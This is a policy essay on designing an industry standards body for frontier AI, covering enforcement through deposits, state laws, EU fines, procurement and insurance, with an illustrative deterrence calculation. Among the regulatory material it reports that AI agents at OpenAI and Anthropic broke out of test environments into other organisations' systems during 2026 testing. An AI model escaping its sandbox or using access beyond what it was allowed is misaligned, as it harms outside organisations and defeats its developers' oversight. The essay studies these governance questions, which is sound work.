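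A thorough inspection of an AI company may also reveal how it trains its models, a trade secret that rivals would pay a great deal for, whereas a nuclear inspector learns how a utility maintains its pumps, which is of little use to a competitor. INPO borrows engineers from one utility to inspect another, but the AI authority could not easily borrow engineers from Google to inspect OpenAI. It would need its own experts, and Hassabis argued that the industry should provide most of the money to attract them and to pay for large-scale testing. If the authority kept its findings confidential, as INPO does, no agency with the power to shut down a model would read them.

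INPO also covers its whole industry, whereas many AI developers would start outside the AI authority. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to face the first round of evaluations, though they could later if their models are capable enough. Hoffman wrote in September that Zuckerberg did not want to take part in a joint body. Twelve days later Meta signed the White House accord, which does not make it answer to its rivals. Chinese developers would be even harder to include. Fortune (2026) described growing support for a FINRA-style body and, in the same newsletter, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had shocked the world.

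Companies outside the body make the three-member problem worse. In the example above, the body covered the whole industry until it expelled a member. If it covered only three of six comparable companies, the benefit to each member would be $150 million a year, and even before any expulsion, following the rules would cost more than membership was worth.

The largest difference is that nuclear operators have a regulator with power over them. The NRC can close a reactor, as it did at Peach Bottom, and nobody may run one without its licence. No American agency licenses AI models. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre tests some models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, and some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for the testing that the newest models need. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier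 AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wants to contribute to industry-wide standards instead. If the planned authority wrote to the board of a company that had ignored it, as Pate did in 1988, the directors could ignore the letter too.

### Who would write the rules

Supporters argue that even the most careful AI company would lose too much by slowing down alone. An article in Lawfare calls this a collective action problem: every developer might prefer stricter safety, but none will adopt it unless the others do too. The article proposes a self-regulatory body under federal supervision and cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Both points favor government involvement, so they give the planned authority only limited support.

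Speed is a better argument for it. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out that AI changes much faster than federal agencies can normally write rules. A private body could revise a test within weeks of discovering that models had learned to pass it without being safe. It could also pay enough to attract specialists from the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, adds that the companies already have internal safety systems, and prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Political independence matters if a president might punish a company for its politics, but a body independent of the White House could still depend on Google.

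Smaller companies suspect that the founders will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write the rules, which companies should have a say, and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

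Founders could burden small rivals without writing an unfair rule. Suppose the authority requires tests that cost $10 million for each new model. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $100 million. If large customers began to insist on the authority's approval, the small company would have to pay for the tests or lose those customers, even if its models were no more dangerous than its competitors'.

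The plan partly addresses this. The rules would apply only to models above a capability threshold, so most small developers would be exempt and the founders would bear the first costs. That is fair as long as the threshold reflects how dangerous the models are. But the authority would also set the threshold, and its founders could lower it to cover a cheaper competitor that was catching up, or set it just high enough to exempt their own profitable older models. Hassabis's board of independent experts would guard against both, provided the founders could not choose or dismiss its members at will.

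Gomez has a commercial interest in light rules, and the founders have one in rules they can easily afford. Nuclear utilities had much less reason to suspect that INPO's standards were meant to drive out competitors, because they did not share a market. An AI authority would face that suspicion every time it disciplined a smaller company, and could be accused of leniency whenever it spared a founder.

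Government supervision would solve some of these problems and create others. The Cato Institute (2026) calls the SEC a "public backstop" for FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, policy experts who include former officials of the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, also describe SEC supervision as part of the model that Hassabis wanted to copy. The planned authority copies the industry body in that model but has no government supervisor.

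However, a private body with government power faces constitutional objections. WLF has raised such objections against a FINRA for AI, and Alpine Securities raised them against FINRA itself. The authority avoids most of them because it has no legal power, but for the same reason it cannot stop a company from leaving. It also lacks legal protection when its members cooperate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety work even when it is clearly beneficial.

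According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The founders could address this concern by publishing what the authority will do when one of the three breaks a rule. INPO's record suggests that the penalty need not be expulsion, but INPO had inspectors inside every plant, an insurer that charged for bad ratings and a regulator that could shut down the reactor.

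## Enforcement designs for frontier AI commitments

The designers of an AI standards body would have to find substitutes for the inspectors, insurer and regulator behind INPO's ratings. Judging by the record in other industries, effective enforcement needs promises precise enough that a breach can be identified, a way to detect breaches without relying on the company, and a decision-maker that the company's rivals do not control. It also needs penalties milder than expulsion, consequences outside the body, and a way for offenders to return.

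### Promises, detection and judgement

AI companies make some serious promises in their safety policies, but they usually decide for themselves when those promises apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of these policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and nine specified when or how often the company would test its models. A self-regulatory body could hardly enforce a company's promise to stop when its safeguards are insufficient, because the company judges whether they are sufficient.

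A more precise promise might read: "Before anyone outside the company can use a new model, even as a preview, an evaluator from an approved list will spend at least four weeks testing whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. The company will publish the results on the day of release." A self-regulatory body could check this from dates and documents, and a company could not avoid the requirement by calling a release experimental. But a fixed test goes out of date quickly, so the body would have to revise it often.

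Companies can dispute even a fairly clear promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a policy of placing each new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-6 Astra and two earlier models without assigning any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and it had evaluated the models under an older framework. But the Midas Project, which spotted the missing tiers, says the older framework does not assess loss of control, so those evaluations can't easily replace the tier for that danger.

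A company can also rewrite an inconvenient promise. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change to their safety framework and justify it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A stricter design would delay each change until a notice period ends and would not apply it to any model already in testing.

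To help the self-regulatory body detect violations, the evaluator could report to it directly instead of through the company. The company's cloud provider could also confirm when a training run ended, much as banks now confirm futures brokers' balances. The body would need a contractual right to this information, because a company with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer it.

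Dates and documents cannot show whether a company's internal safeguards work. To test them, a body would need the right to send in its own researchers and repeat the visits as the company's systems change. Some visits would have to be at short notice so that the company could not prepare.

Employees are another source of information. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who report certain dangers or violations, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the protection. A private body could partly fill the gap by requiring its members to protect anyone who reports a breach, including contractors.

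Having a panel of people with no financial interest in any AI developer decide whether a breach occurred would reduce the risks of favouritism and of an antitrust suit. Its members would need fixed terms, and the companies would have to pay for its work in advance so that they could not cut its budget during a case.

Such people would be hard to find. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, had 13 writers and five advisers. The report disclosed that by the time it came out, one writer had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. These moves were not improper, but a panel would need rules on past and future employers, and strict rules would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates.

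### Penalties short of expulsion

Publishing violations is the easiest penalty to impose. The body could name the company and the model and state which test was missing, with little risk of a defamation suit. Public criticism may have helped prompt xAI to publish its late safety report in 2025. However, publicity does little harm to a company whose customers keep buying, and a company that expects to release the best model of the year may accept some bad press.

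Losing a deposit would cost a company more, and the company could not avoid the loss by resigning. Each company would place money with an independent trustee when it joined, and the trustee would pay out part of it after a breach. The money should go to something like safety research. If it went to the other members, they would profit from finding a rival guilty.

Companies would have to agree on the size of the deposit, and would probably choose a small one. American courts may also refuse to enforce a sum set in a contract if they consider it a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. They allow more leeway when harm is hard to estimate, as it is for a skipped safety test, but a very large deposit would still be open to legal challenge.

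Withdrawing shared services is riskier, because a company that lost access to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of safety information would be more likely to release an unsafe model. An industry body could instead take away an offender's vote or its right to advertise its membership, while still sending it safety warnings.

### Laws that could penalise a broken promise

By December 2026 several governments could penalise at least some failures to keep a safety promise. The New York and Illinois figures below come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

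| Law | Conduct it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing to meet the duties of a general-purpose AI developer | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Breaking the company's own framework, misleading the public about it, or failing to publish documents or report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois laws | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
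| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

The EU's fines are by far the largest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A code of practice explains in more detail how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to any of these developers that sell in the EU. Leaving the code would therefore free a company from much less than leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did.

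The code also has exceptions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, explains that signatories must use outside evaluators unless they cannot find a suitable expert or the model is similar to one already considered safe. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a company that wanted to skip a test could claim either one.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first case likely to test these powers. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing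 the companies' replies to its questions.

However, the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the exemption does protect the companies, the EU's fines will be least useful while a company is still testing a dangerous model, which is when many of its safety promises matter most.

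California has gone furthest in turning a company's own promise into a legal duty. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with $30 billion in yearly sales, since it takes in that much about every 18 minutes. If a court found that OpenAI's missing tiers broke the law and counted four violations for each of the three releases, the most it could impose would be $12 million.

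The law also did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, because the state did not consider it serious enough, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A critical incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so a break-in at another company may not qualify.

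The attorney general opened a formal investigation of the breach anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The request is a good sign, though stricter rules are easier for a company to accept when its rivals must follow them too.

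Outside audits have been harder to get into law. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside review from their bills before the final versions. Illinois kept the requirement, and from 2028 large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks many developers will probably follow the strictest common state standard everywhere, so the Illinois rule could have national effects. But the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, and KPMG considers the future of some of them unclear.

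Supporters of these laws expect transparency to matter more than fines. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also favour this approach, but want California to develop more evaluators and ensure that the government learns of serious incidents. The dispute over OpenAI's tiers supports both views, because publication allowed a small watchdog to notice the omission but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law.

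The Federal Trade Commission can act without a law specific to AI. If a company tells customers that outsiders test all its models and then skips a test, it may have deceived them, even if the pledge contains no penalty. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

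These inquiries have consequences even though the agency has announced no finding against either company. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models, and it warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. If officials choose targets for political reasons, companies will learn to avoid offending officials rather than to keep their promises.

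Deception law works best when a company has made a definite claim to customers. A vague pledge is hard to prove false, and a company that reserves the right to change its framework has a defence. Investors can also sue a listed company over materially false statements about safety if the share price falls when the truth comes out. Anthropic has faced this risk since it listed its shares in November 2026.

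### Purchasing, insurance and computing power

Government agencies that buy AI could also require a supplier to certify, before each contract, that it has carried out its promised evaluations. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false certification to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss. Insiders who bring successful cases receive a share of the money, so the law would also improve detection. Agencies could also make it a condition of sale that developers let the Commerce Department's AI standards centre test models before release. Five developers had agreed to such testing by June 2026, according to CSIS.

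Withholding federal contracts is a limited penalty because they are small compared with what a leading model can earn. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth at most $200 million each. Officials may also use contracts to punish a company for keeping its limits on how its models are used. In early 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A purchasing rule would have to restrict officials to checking whether the company had kept its published promises.

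Insurers could charge more for models that no outsider has tested, as the nuclear operators' insurer does for badly rated plants. But reactor owners must carry insurance, while the largest AI companies can cover many losses themselves. Insurers also have little data on AI accidents, and some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. Higher premiums would be a strong penalty only if a law required developers to carry insurance, and even then insurers would need several years to learn how to price it.

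Cloud and chip suppliers could do more, because a developer cannot train a large model without computing power. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the operators would also have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. CSIS reports that SB 53 and the New York law place duties only on developers.

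Without such a law, suppliers have little reason to act. Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories of the White House accord, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers in which they have invested, so cutting off a customer would hurt their profits. If suppliers agreed to cut off a customer together, the customer could sue them for a boycott. A supplier could more safely write its own contract term denying new capacity to any customer that released an untested model, until the customer completed the test. Such a term would have less effect on companies that own their data centres.

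### Readmission

Companies should know in advance what they must do to return after suspension or expulsion. A company that missed an evaluation could complete it under outside supervision, publish the result, correct any problem it revealed and replace the lost deposit. This might take a few months, far less time than a timber company needs to restore a forest. The body could also suspend the company's voting rights for a minimum period, so that companies could not delay an evaluation without penalty.

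The readmission process could fail by being too easy or too hard. If a company can return at once, it has lost almost nothing, and if it has no realistic prospect of returning, it has no reason to cooperate. Some harm is also permanent. If a company releases a model's weights for download and a later test shows that the model is dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

### One skipped test under three designs

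Suppose a company with $30 billion in yearly sales has promised an outside evaluation of each new model. Skipping one evaluation would let it release a model six weeks early and earn an extra $300 million. In the terms used earlier, the company will keep its promise only if G, the gain from breaking it, is less than d(eV + F). All figures here are illustrative.

Under a bare pledge, the company has no membership to lose, so V is zero. It does not have to publish test results, so outsiders have a 40% chance of discovering that it skipped the test. Bad publicity would cost it $50 million. Its expected loss is 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million, so it releases the model early.

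In a private membership body, the evaluator reports directly to the body, which raises the chance of detection to 90%. Membership is worth $400 million, but the body has few members and expels only one in ten of the offenders it catches. A company that is caught also forfeits a $100 million deposit and loses the same $50 million from bad publicity. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 × $400 million + $150 million), or $171 million. This is much more than before, but the company still gains by releasing the model early.

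A body backed by law has the same evaluators, deposit and publicity, but it refers breaches to a regulator. The regulator fines the company $300 million, or 1% of its sales, in half of these cases. In four-fifths of all cases, it orders the company to withdraw the model until the test is complete, which costs the company $200 million. On average, these two penalties add $310 million to F. Even if the body never expels anyone, the expected loss is 0.9 × $460 million, or $414 million, and the company waits for the test.

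| Design | d | eV | F | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge | 40% | $0 | $50 million | $20 million | Release early |
| Private body | 90% | $40 million | $150 million | $171 million | Release early |
| Body backed by law | 90% | $0 | $460 million | $414 million | Wait for the test |

The private body could also deter the company by expelling every offender, which would raise the expected loss to $495 million, but a body with three members could not credibly threaten to do so. A deposit of about $250 million would deter the company without more frequent expulsions. However, the company would have to agree to the deposit before it knew how much it might gain from a future breach.

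How much legal backing helps depends on the size of the penalty. If the regulator in the example could impose no more than California's $1 million for a single violation, and could not withdraw the model, legal backing would add less than $1 million to the expected loss. Even the stronger regulator would fail to deter an early release worth $1 billion, perhaps because it would win the company a lasting lead. To succeed, the regulator would have to come close to imposing the EU's maximum fine, $900 million for this company, every time. A long court case would weaken the threat further.

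### Objections and replies

Penalties may lead companies to promise less. A company's lawyers will much more readily approve a bold statement that nobody can enforce than a modest one that could cost $300 million. SB 53 and the EU code suggest that this worry is justified, since both became weaker on outside evaluation during drafting. One answer is to keep a few enforceable promises separate from a company's broader ambitions, so that the lawyers do not have to weaken both. An evaluation that always takes place is also more useful to the public than a promise to halt development that the company can interpret as it likes. But only a legal minimum would stop companies from choosing very easy promises.

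Penalties may also discourage companies from joining or from admitting mistakes. To attract members, a body can start with small deposits and raise them as membership becomes more valuable. Companies have a financial reason to admit an accident only if the penalty for confessing is lower than what they would lose on average by hiding it. For example, if a company has a 30% chance of being caught and would then lose $100 million, the penalty for confessing must be below $30 million.

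Aviation has used this approach for decades. American pilots who report their own unintentional violations to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An AI body could similarly reduce penalties for accidents that companies report promptly. It should not do so for a company that deliberately skipped a test to release a model early, because companies could then plan to skip tests, confess, and keep most of the profit.

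The hardest objection to answer is that some developers may stay outside. A foreign company does not have to join an American body, and the developer of an open-weight model may earn too little from it to fear losing customers. State laws leave gaps too. SB 53 applies its framework rules only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. CSIS, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the 10²⁶ threshold in May 2026 and about 15 more above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use for training, so the true numbers may be higher.

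The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a covered model there, wherever it is based, and EU officials can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. Government buyers and cloud providers can refuse to use or host untested models. These measures would reduce sales for companies outside the industry body, but they would not stop people from running a model they had already downloaded. Nonmembers also make it harder to discipline members, because a company that fears losing its lead to a rival with an untested model has more to gain from skipping its own test. A government can reduce that temptation better than a private body can, because its rules can cover everyone who sells in its market and not only the companies that join.
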